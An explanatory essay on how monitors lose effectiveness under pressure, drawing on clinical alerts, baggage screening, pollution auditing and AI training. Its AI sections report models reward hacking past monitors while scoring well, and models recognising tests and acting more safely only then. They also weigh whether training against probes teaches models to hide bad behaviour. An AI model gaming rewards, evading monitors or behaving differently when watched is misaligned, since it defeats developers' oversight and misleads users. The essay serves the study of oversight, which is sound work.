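Someone usually has to act on an alarm, and people who receive many alarms may stop responding. Medical software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to these alerts over three and a half years.

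Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder, repeated or not, that they received during a patient's visit. If that drop compounds, a clinician with five reminders is about a quarter as likely to accept each one as a clinician with only one. Repetition was separately associated with lower acceptance, which fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

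Adding alarms can therefore mean that fewer problems get attention. Suppose software with two reminders per visit identifies 80% of problems and clinicians act on 60% of its reminders, so 48% of the problems get attention. A more sensitive version identifies 90% but produces four reminders per visit. If the 30% drop for each added reminder is causal, clinicians act on about 29%, and only 26% of the problems get attention. But the drop may not be entirely causal, because patients with more reminders tend to have more complicated conditions, and a clinician may reasonably put off a routine test to deal with something urgent.

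Evidence is mixed on whether people respond less to an alarm as it becomes familiar. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in responses to newly introduced reminders, and no effect of the number of patients a clinician saw. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard, found that doctors' responses to messages about recruiting patients for research fell by an average of 2.7% every two weeks. Those messages asked for extra work that did not directly help the doctor treat the patient, which may have made them easier to ignore.

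Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of the drug alerts they received. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. A falling acceptance rate is therefore evidence of decay only if clinicians also get worse at telling useful alerts from useless ones.

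### Missing what is rare

People who search for dangerous items can also miss them because the items are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

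Wolfe and colleagues later attributed most of this effect to a shift in threshold, not a loss of ability to see the target. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to increase misses from 7% to 30% would also cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to about 0.5%. That trade-off is sensible if both errors matter equally, but not if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft. A shift in threshold also explains why Gur and colleagues (2003) seemed not to find the effect in radiology. They varied how often abnormalities appeared in chest images, from 2% to 28%, and found no significant change in AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

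In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff challenged the original result. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggested that people had seen the target but pressed the usual key too quickly. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses therefore account for some misses in simple tasks but probably not for most in difficult ones.

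In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among working radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. Knowing they were in a study may also have made them more attentive, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

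This effect means people should catch a larger share of targets as targets become more common, which runs against the usual worry about accumulating harm. Once a safeguard has made harm rare, the people watching for it are more likely to miss the next case. In the laboratory, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again.

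### When the meaning of a threat shifts

Levari and colleagues (2018) seem to have found the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. Volunteers judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call some dots blue that they had called purple before. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more innocuous ones. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to be consistent, did not prevent it in the colour task.

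Rarity thus made Levari's volunteers flag more cases and Wolfe's flag fewer. Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both effects with the coloured dots. When blue became rare, people called more ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if they got feedback after every answer. Many working monitors get partial feedback, because someone investigates their alarms and tells them which were false, but their misses often stay unknown. That would probably push them towards flagging less, although neither experiment tested partial feedback of this kind.

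In most of their experiments, Levari and colleagues made the threat rarer, which would lead a monitor to raise more false alarms. In the experiment most relevant to growing harm, they made blue dots more common, and people became less willing to call a dot blue. An inspector who sees more and more serious violations might likewise start to pass moderate ones, much as NASA came to accept O-ring erosion. But the experiment used coloured dots and lasted less than an hour. An inspector with written criteria or fixed reference cases also has a standard that does not depend on that week's other cases.

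## Testing whether a monitor still works

A monitor may raise few alarms because the system is safe or because the monitor has stopped detecting harm. According to the alarm equation, we can't tell which from the number of alarms alone. Zhou and Tao faced this ambiguity in an October 2026 training experiment, even though every monitor they used had passed a test beforehand.

### Three monitors that passed the same test

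Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems. The reward depended on one visible test per problem, so the model could earn it by passing that test without solving the problem. They tried three monitors, each of which could lower the reward. One was an activation probe. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since the usual hack in this set-up needed little reasoning. One of these took readings at five points and the other at only one.

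To qualify, a monitor had to reach an AUC of at least 0.65 on 256 recorded attempts, half of them hacks. The probe scored 0.775, the five-point monitor 0.751 and the one-point monitor 0.732. A model judge scored 0.505, so Zhou and Tao left it out. They then trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor | Median score after training | Share of attempts that were hacks, by run |
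|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Probe | near zero | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Five-point | zero | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One-point | zero | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The last two monitors gave a median score of zero in six runs, although hacking in those runs ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Averages were no more informative, since the one-point run with the most hacking had the lowest average score. The penalty probably made low scores easy to reach because it compared each attempt only with others on the same problem, not with an absolute standard.

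The probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on readings taken at the end of the model's program, but in training the reading came after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. At that position the probe's score was near zero from the first recorded step, so it never gave a useful signal during training. Testing the probe beforehand on a few known hacks, with the same added question and reading position, could have revealed this. The same test would not have caught the failures of the other two monitors, which happened only after training had changed the model.

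Zhou and Tao identified the hacking by running the finished programs on hidden tests that did not affect the reward, and they conclude that any monitor used in training needs an outside check on this kind of behaviour. Their own check was fairly weak, because it used only two hidden tests per problem and a program could pass both without being a general solution. Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same monitor reading can accompany very different behaviour, but not to estimate how often this happens or to rank the monitors. Even in the best runs, 9% to 16% of attempts involved hacking.

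Hidden tests work for programs because a computer can check the result. For many other harms, no one can check every case, so the alternative is to test the monitor itself.

### Proof tests

Engineers have long had this problem with devices that sit idle most of the time, such as a valve that should close if the pressure gets too high. If the valve jams, nobody notices until it is needed. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore relies on proof tests, which exercise the device at regular intervals to reveal hidden failures.

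Let r be the rate of undetected failures and T the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that the device has failed is about rt when rt is small. It rises from zero to about rT just before the next test, so the average is about rT/2. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), gives this formula for devices that are needed no more than once a year and take little time to repair. With two undetected failures per million hours, the average probability is 0.88% for yearly tests and 0.07% for monthly ones.

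In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also describe this average as the share of a test interval for which the device is down. That reading suits a monitor in constant use. If harm arrives evenly over time, a monitor that is down 0.88% of the time misses 0.88% of the harm through downtime alone. It would miss a much larger share of the harm from an attacker who can tell when it is down.

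The failure rate may also rise between tests, for instance because training keeps pushing against the monitor. If it grows as r₀ + at, the probability of failure by time t is r₀t + at²/2, and the average becomes

r₀T/2 + aT²/6.

The second term is proportional to the square of the interval, so it is 144 times larger for yearly tests than for monthly ones. This assumes that each test, with any repair that follows, returns the failure rate to r₀. If the repair fixes failures without relieving the pressure, the rate keeps climbing.

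Tests can also miss some kinds of failure. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the average into two parts. If tests reveal a share c of failures and the device is in service for a time L, the average is crT/2 + (1 − c)rL/2. The second part, which covers the failures that tests miss, doesn't depend on T.

The table starts from two failures per million hours. In the second and third rows, the rate doubles over a year.

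| Assumption | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.88% | 0.073% |
| Rising rate, reset by each test | 1.17% | 0.075% |
| Rising rate, never reset (first year) | 1.17% | 0.109% |
| Constant rate, tests miss 10% of failures, ten years in service | 1.66% | 0.94% |

Over ten years, monthly tests that miss a tenth of failures are slightly worse than perfect yearly tests. The Eritrean malaria tests are an extreme case of the same problem, because checking the same reference samples more often would have changed nothing.

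In the formulas, a device is either working or failed. This suits a valve better than a monitor, because a monitor's detection rate can fall from 90% to 60% while it still reacts to an obvious test case. To notice the drop, somebody has to test the monitor on many realistic cases and count how many it catches.

### Known positives at airports

Airports test security officers on a large scale with threat image projection (TIP). An X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the officer reports it. Regulators in many countries require TIP. At many European airports, an officer whose score falls too low must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. TIP also gives officers feedback and makes threats appear more often, which should reduce the misses that occur because real threats are rare.

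A planted case is useful only if people treat it like a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to float or pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

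Officers at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, so recognising fakes could have inflated the score by at most six percentage points. The score is still weak evidence about real attacks, because TIP tests only whether officers can read the image. It doesn't test whether the machine produces a good image of every explosive, or whether officers search bags well.

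Covert tests cover more of the process, because someone carries a simulated weapon or bomb through the checkpoint. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had airports test their own officers this way, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that officers did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggested that the airports' results had been too good. GAO also found gaps in the TIP data. Software problems had kept TIP switched off for long periods on some new machines, and nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results in 2013. TSA had no procedure for identifying the airports that hadn't sent results.

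GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares the results of local testers and TSA headquarters teams, using about 12,000 covert tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Headquarters teams found lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did in all three half-years, and the gap was larger than TSA considered acceptable. The results for checked baggage agreed well enough.

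GAO's auditors found some likely reasons when they watched local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, as he routinely did. At another, an officer said that staff often recognised the tests because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams built their own test devices, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some devices were probably easier to find than others.

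The government classifies the detection rates, and the only public figure for this period is unofficial. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote an unnamed source as saying that officers, equipment or procedures failed in more than half of a separate set of tests by the Department of Homeland Security. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." This failure rate can't be compared directly with the 88% that European officers caught in TIP, since the countries, the threats and the parts of the process tested all differ. But a high TIP score is compatible with poor detection at the checkpoint.

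TSA's inspection office picks airports at random for its own tests and tells the local director only just before testing begins. Its testers go through several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. The office also discards results from officers who have already faced the same test item. In 2018 TSA began to judge airport directors partly on how closely their local results matched those from headquarters, which gives directors less reason to make local tests easy.

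Planted cases can be unrepresentative for AI monitors too. Zhou and Tao cite evidence that monitors trained on hacks a model was told to commit may miss the hacks the model learns through reinforcement learning. The number of cases also limits what a test can establish. If a monitor catches all 30 planted cases, its true miss rate on such cases could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses.

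### Estimating missed harm from two monitors

Evaluators can run two monitors on the same cases to estimate how much harm both have missed, without planting any test cases. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals they cannot see all at once.

Suppose one monitor finds 60 harmful cases, another finds 50, and 30 of these cases are found by both. The second monitor caught 30 of the first one's 60 cases, or half. If the monitors' misses are unrelated, it also caught about half of all harmful cases, so the total is about 50/0.5 = 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. The monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so both missed about 20. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 16 either way.

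The method requires someone to confirm that the flagged cases are harmful, since false alarms on only one list would inflate the estimate. It also depends heavily on the assumption about misses. If there are 50 more harmful cases that neither monitor can detect, the lists don't change and the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 150 and the monitors have missed 70 cases rather than 20.

A smaller shared weakness can distort the estimate almost as much. Suppose half of 100 harmful cases are easy and half are hard, and each monitor catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 cases, with about 41 in common, so the estimated total is 61. Together the monitors have found 59 different cases, which suggests that they missed only two, when they actually missed 41. Two monitors that agree closely may both be good or may both be finding the easy cases.

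Pressure makes this error worse. If half of the visible cases in the earlier example move into the shared blind spot, the lists shrink to 30 and 25, with 15 in common. The estimate drops from 100 to 50, although the true number is still 150.

Safety engineers allow for a similar problem when they install two devices in case one fails. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) include a common-cause fraction, the share of failures that disable both devices at once. This fraction may be large for AI monitors. Wong and colleagues found that judges can lose accuracy even when a developer trains a model only against a different judge. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators Anthropic used came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

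The direct check is to inspect a random sample of the cases that neither monitor flagged, but this takes a lot of work when harm is rare. Inspecting about 10,000 out of 100,000 cases would find roughly two harmful ones if the monitors had missed 20, or seven if they had missed 70. The inspectors would also need to recognise harm that both monitors had missed.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This threatens any attempt to judge a model by its behaviour in a simulated situation, including the outside checks that a developer might use when a monitor's scores are no longer reliable.

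The most careful published measurement is by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model did better than its older ones.

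An AUC of 0.89 leaves many individual cases uncertain, but a model could still hide bad behaviour by misbehaving only when it was nearly certain that nobody was testing it. If the scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that mistakes 1% of tests for real use could correctly identify about 9% of real conversations at an AUC of 0.76 and 28% at 0.89.

These measurements depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in the scores. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The figures are an upper limit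 only if the model answers honestly. Asking could also make a model more likely to call any conversation a test, but this would not change the AUC if it raised all the scores about equally.

Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this count is only a lower limit on how often a model suspects a test. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which models that did not reason before answering mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it.

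Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always express. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The comparison is useful for finding unrealistic tests, but the report acknowledges that a model's failure to mention being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

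### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, found signs that models act more safely when they suspect a test. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that required a single response and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

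If suspicion caused that difference, the error in the measured unsafe rate would grow with how often the model suspected a test. A model with these rates that suspected a test in 19% of episodes would have a measured unsafe rate of 36%, 3 points below the true 39%. If it always suspected a test, the measured rate would be 24%. But the comparison shows only a correlation, which may arise because some tasks seem more artificial to the model and are also easier for it to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and considered refusing, but went ahead because it thought the evaluators wanted the task done.

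Experiments that intervene on models' awareness of being tested give mixed results. Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of such effects vary between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. That result is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns what a model writes about a test, and a model that recognises the test without mentioning it could still behave differently.

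*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs contained so many mentions of being tested that the results would be unreliable. Good behaviour in those tests could no longer show how the model would behave with real users. Bad behaviour is not entirely clear evidence either, since Li and colleagues point out that a model that detects a simulation may act badly because nothing there has consequences.

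Evaluators with access to a model's internal state can also try adjusting its activations so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could tell that the adjustment had worked because they already knew the hidden behaviour they had trained in. An evaluator who tries this on an ordinary model has no known hidden behaviour to compare the result with.

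## Keeping pressure off the signal

A test can reveal that a monitor has decayed, but a repaired monitor will decay again if the pressure stays the same. Designers can reduce the pressure by limiting how much the watched party can learn about the signal, influence it or gain from a good reading. Pollution regulators have tried all three, and researchers have checked the results against independent measurements.

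### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

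The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who was paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

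Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table follows from their estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings above the legal limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings above the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations reported, as a share of actual violations | 35% | 86% |

The last row compares totals, so it equals the detection rate only if auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the result can't be due to better auditors.

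For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings in the old reports fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. A regulator could have noticed this warning sign without visiting a plant, although plants that aimed to comply as cheaply as possible might produce some clustering too.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

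The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor's reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeated readings. Under the new system, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day.

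### Monitoring on days that nobody can predict

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap did not appear around sites that took readings every day or sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit, and it disappeared when a site shut down.

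The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, so the readings were least accurate when a violation was most likely. If pollution at ground level follows the satellite data, a 7% gap makes the recorded average about 5.5% too low. A true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would appear as 14.6, just under the limit of 15 at the time.

When a site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to monitor and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days. Local governments probably played a part, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day.

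If a monitor samples every sixth day on a published schedule, clean air on the sampled day alone can improve the record as much as clean air on all six days. If nobody can predict the sampling day, one clean day in six improves the expected record only a sixth as much. That matches its effect on the true average, so polluters can improve the record only by improving the air. But local staff need some notice to handle the filters, and Zou doubts that a random schedule drawn up in advance would stay hidden from polluters.

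More frequent monitoring makes secrecy unnecessary. At sites that took readings every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Daily monitoring leaves no unmonitored days to exploit, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day.

A monitor that should run all the time can still be switched off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Zou told Resources about a remedy used in the EPA's Acid Rain Program. When a power plant is missing too much data, the program fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent readings. The plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor,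 and Zou says very little data is missing.

### Automatic stations in China

Until 2012, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and sent the figures to the central government, which judged local officials partly on those figures but did not validate them. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it and the public readings in real time and checked nearby stations for inconsistencies. The instruments for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

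Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-automation average, as soon as a city automated its stations. Satellite measurements showed no jump at that time, which suggests that the earlier figures had been too low, not that the air had suddenly got worse. The satellite measures particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so it is a rough guide to the air people breathe, but this comparison only required a measure that the change in reporting didn't affect.

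Cities could automate before their deadline, and some might have picked a convenient date. Among cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities separately and found a statistically significant jump in 33. Jumps tended to be larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, so the old figures also understated the differences between cities.

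After the stations were automated, city governments still operated them, and some officials tampered with them. In 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run the stations. It paid them directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that cities then began to buy other goods and services from the firm that ran their stations. The probability that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

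After these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite measurements did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform. Cities also penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Paying a monitor centrally is therefore not enough if the party it monitors can reward it in another way. The government could bar the firms from other contracts in the cities they monitor, but that might discourage them from bidding to run the stations.

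Even a station that reports accurately measures only the air around it. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that automation reduced pollution most near the stations, and the effect approached zero beyond 120 kilometres. When people know where a station is, they can concentrate the clean-up around it, much as they do on a particular day when they know the monitoring date.

### Held-out monitors for AI models

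AI developers can keep some monitors independent by leaving them out of training. Developers use a training monitor's verdicts to change the model, for example by penalizing it, but they use a held-out monitor only to check the result. OpenAI's policy is to hide the chain of thought from its graders so that the chain of thought remains available for checking.

A monitor is held out only if its scores don't influence the final model. The scores influence the model if the developer uses them to choose between training runs, stop a run early, drop a dataset, set the size of a penalty or screen flagged attempts out of the training data.

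Some uses of a monitor give the model far more information than others. Choosing one of 100 runs gives it at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Marking each of a million training attempts as pass or fail can give it up to a million bits. This supports MacDermott's view that validating against a detector is safer than training against it. But a few bits can still do damage if some of the candidate runs already produce models that hide their faults better than others.

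### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a developer's training runs produce models that take an average of 50 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. A held-out monitor estimates this rate for each model, and its error also has a standard deviation of 10. The error depends on how the model writes, so testing the same model on more tasks doesn't remove it. The true rates and the errors follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. The developer picks the model with the lowest estimate.

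The last column shows the average estimate from a second monitor that the developer did not use to choose. Its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's.

| Runs compared | First monitor's estimate | True rate | Second monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 28 | 39 | 34 |
| 100 | 15 | 32 | 23 |

Choosing a model by the monitor's estimates lowers the true rate from 50 to 32. Those estimates were correct on average before the developer used them to choose, but the estimate for the chosen model is less than half the true rate. The second monitor also underestimates the true rate, because it shares some of the first one's errors. If its errors were unrelated to the first one's, its estimate would be correct on average.

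That would last only until the developer also used the second monitor to choose between models. A developer who dislikes its estimate, trains more runs and releases the first model that both monitors rate well has used both to choose. It helps to record how many runs were compared and to decide in advance which result would block a release. Like the commitment to react less in Frankel and Kartik's model, that decision works only if the developer keeps to it.

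If a developer never acted on a monitor, the monitor would stay completely independent but prevent nothing. In the example, a developer who refuses to choose by the score releases a model that averages 50 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks instead of 32. The plants in Gujarat presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on the more accurate reports. A reasonable compromise is to use easily replaced monitors for routine choices and save at least one other monitor for the release decision.

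### Should any monitor be used in training?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes its thoughts better and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they will need the other signals to find out what the model is really doing.

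Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the reward hacking study with Wong, opposes treating this as a general ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using a model's internal state. Developers already train on behaviour, which is also a proxy, and he sees no fundamental reason why internal signals should be different. He wants more research and does not claim to know whether companies should use the method on their leading models.

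Nanda also thinks the danger depends on what else the model could learn. If defeating the probe is the only way to score well, training will probably teach the model to do so. If an honest solution is almost as easy, training puts much less pressure on the probe. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that models hacked less often when the problems were easier to solve honestly.

He is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains than about using a fixed probe, because retraining could produce a model whose internal state no probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new one. This is consistent with the localised drift that Wong and colleagues found, but the new probe might share the old one's blind spots.

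A commenter on Nanda's post defends the ban, arguing that developers need interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state, as a held-out test. Nanda replies that these tools may not be good enough for that yet. He also expects companies to avoid using them in training for now because it would complicate their systems. Another commenter estimates that adding them to training would take a few days. If so, companies could start training with these tools before anyone knows how much this damages their other monitors.

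*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, would allow lie detectors in training if they proved robust to the pressure, but says that "the research is not there yet". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable and concludes that developers should probably train on some proxies, and maybe many. It argues that choosing well which proxies to train on and which to keep for evaluation can reduce the risk of scheming, in which a model hides its real goals.

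Timing may also matter. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* accepts training against interpretability tools as long as no training for new capabilities follows. If the two kinds of training alternate, each round of capability training creates new bad behaviour, and each round of training against the monitor selects for the behaviour it misses. As in the earlier selection example, one round would make little difference, but ten could leave mostly harm that the monitor cannot detect. However, a single period of reinforcement learning contains many updates, so it may act more like ten rounds than one.

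The same post says that developers should evaluate the version of the model they had before training it against the monitor, and should trust the new version no more than the old one. The training then can't affect the evaluation, but users would get a model that developers had not evaluated. It might be safer than the old version or better at hiding its faults, and developers would need another held-out monitor to find out which.

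## Cumulative evidence, independent monitors and renewal

Protecting a monitor rarely removes all the pressure on it, so designers also need to plan for a weakened signal. One way is to add up readings that are each too weak to raise an alarm.

### Adding up weak evidence

A three-sigma rule judges each reading separately, so a long run of slightly high readings counts for nothing. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them together. With each reading x measured in standard deviations from a fixed baseline, the monitor updates a running total,

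S = max(0, S + x − k),

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k pulls the total back towards zero while readings are normal. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would offset later harm.

Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a chart with this k detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart with equally rare false alarms. The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm, using h = 8 and k = 0.25, which suits a shift of half a standard deviation. The cumulative sum figures come from a table by the software company SAS, and those for a three-sigma rule that reacts only to high readings are calculated from the normal distribution.

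| Shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 737 | 741 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 161 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum chart detects a half-sigma shift more than five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, but it is slower when the shift is large. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* says engineers therefore often run both charts at once. Running both can almost double the number of false alarms.

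A cumulative sum also limits how much an attacker can do without raising an alarm. Over 100 readings, an attacker who controls every reading can raise them by a total of just under 33 standard deviations (h plus 100 times k). Under the three-sigma rule, the limit is almost 300.

### What a cumulative sum needs

These results depend on a fixed baseline. If the baseline closes a tenth of the gap after each reading, a shift of 0.5 produces gaps of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on, which add up to only 5. Without noise, the total would never reach 8, even with no allowance.

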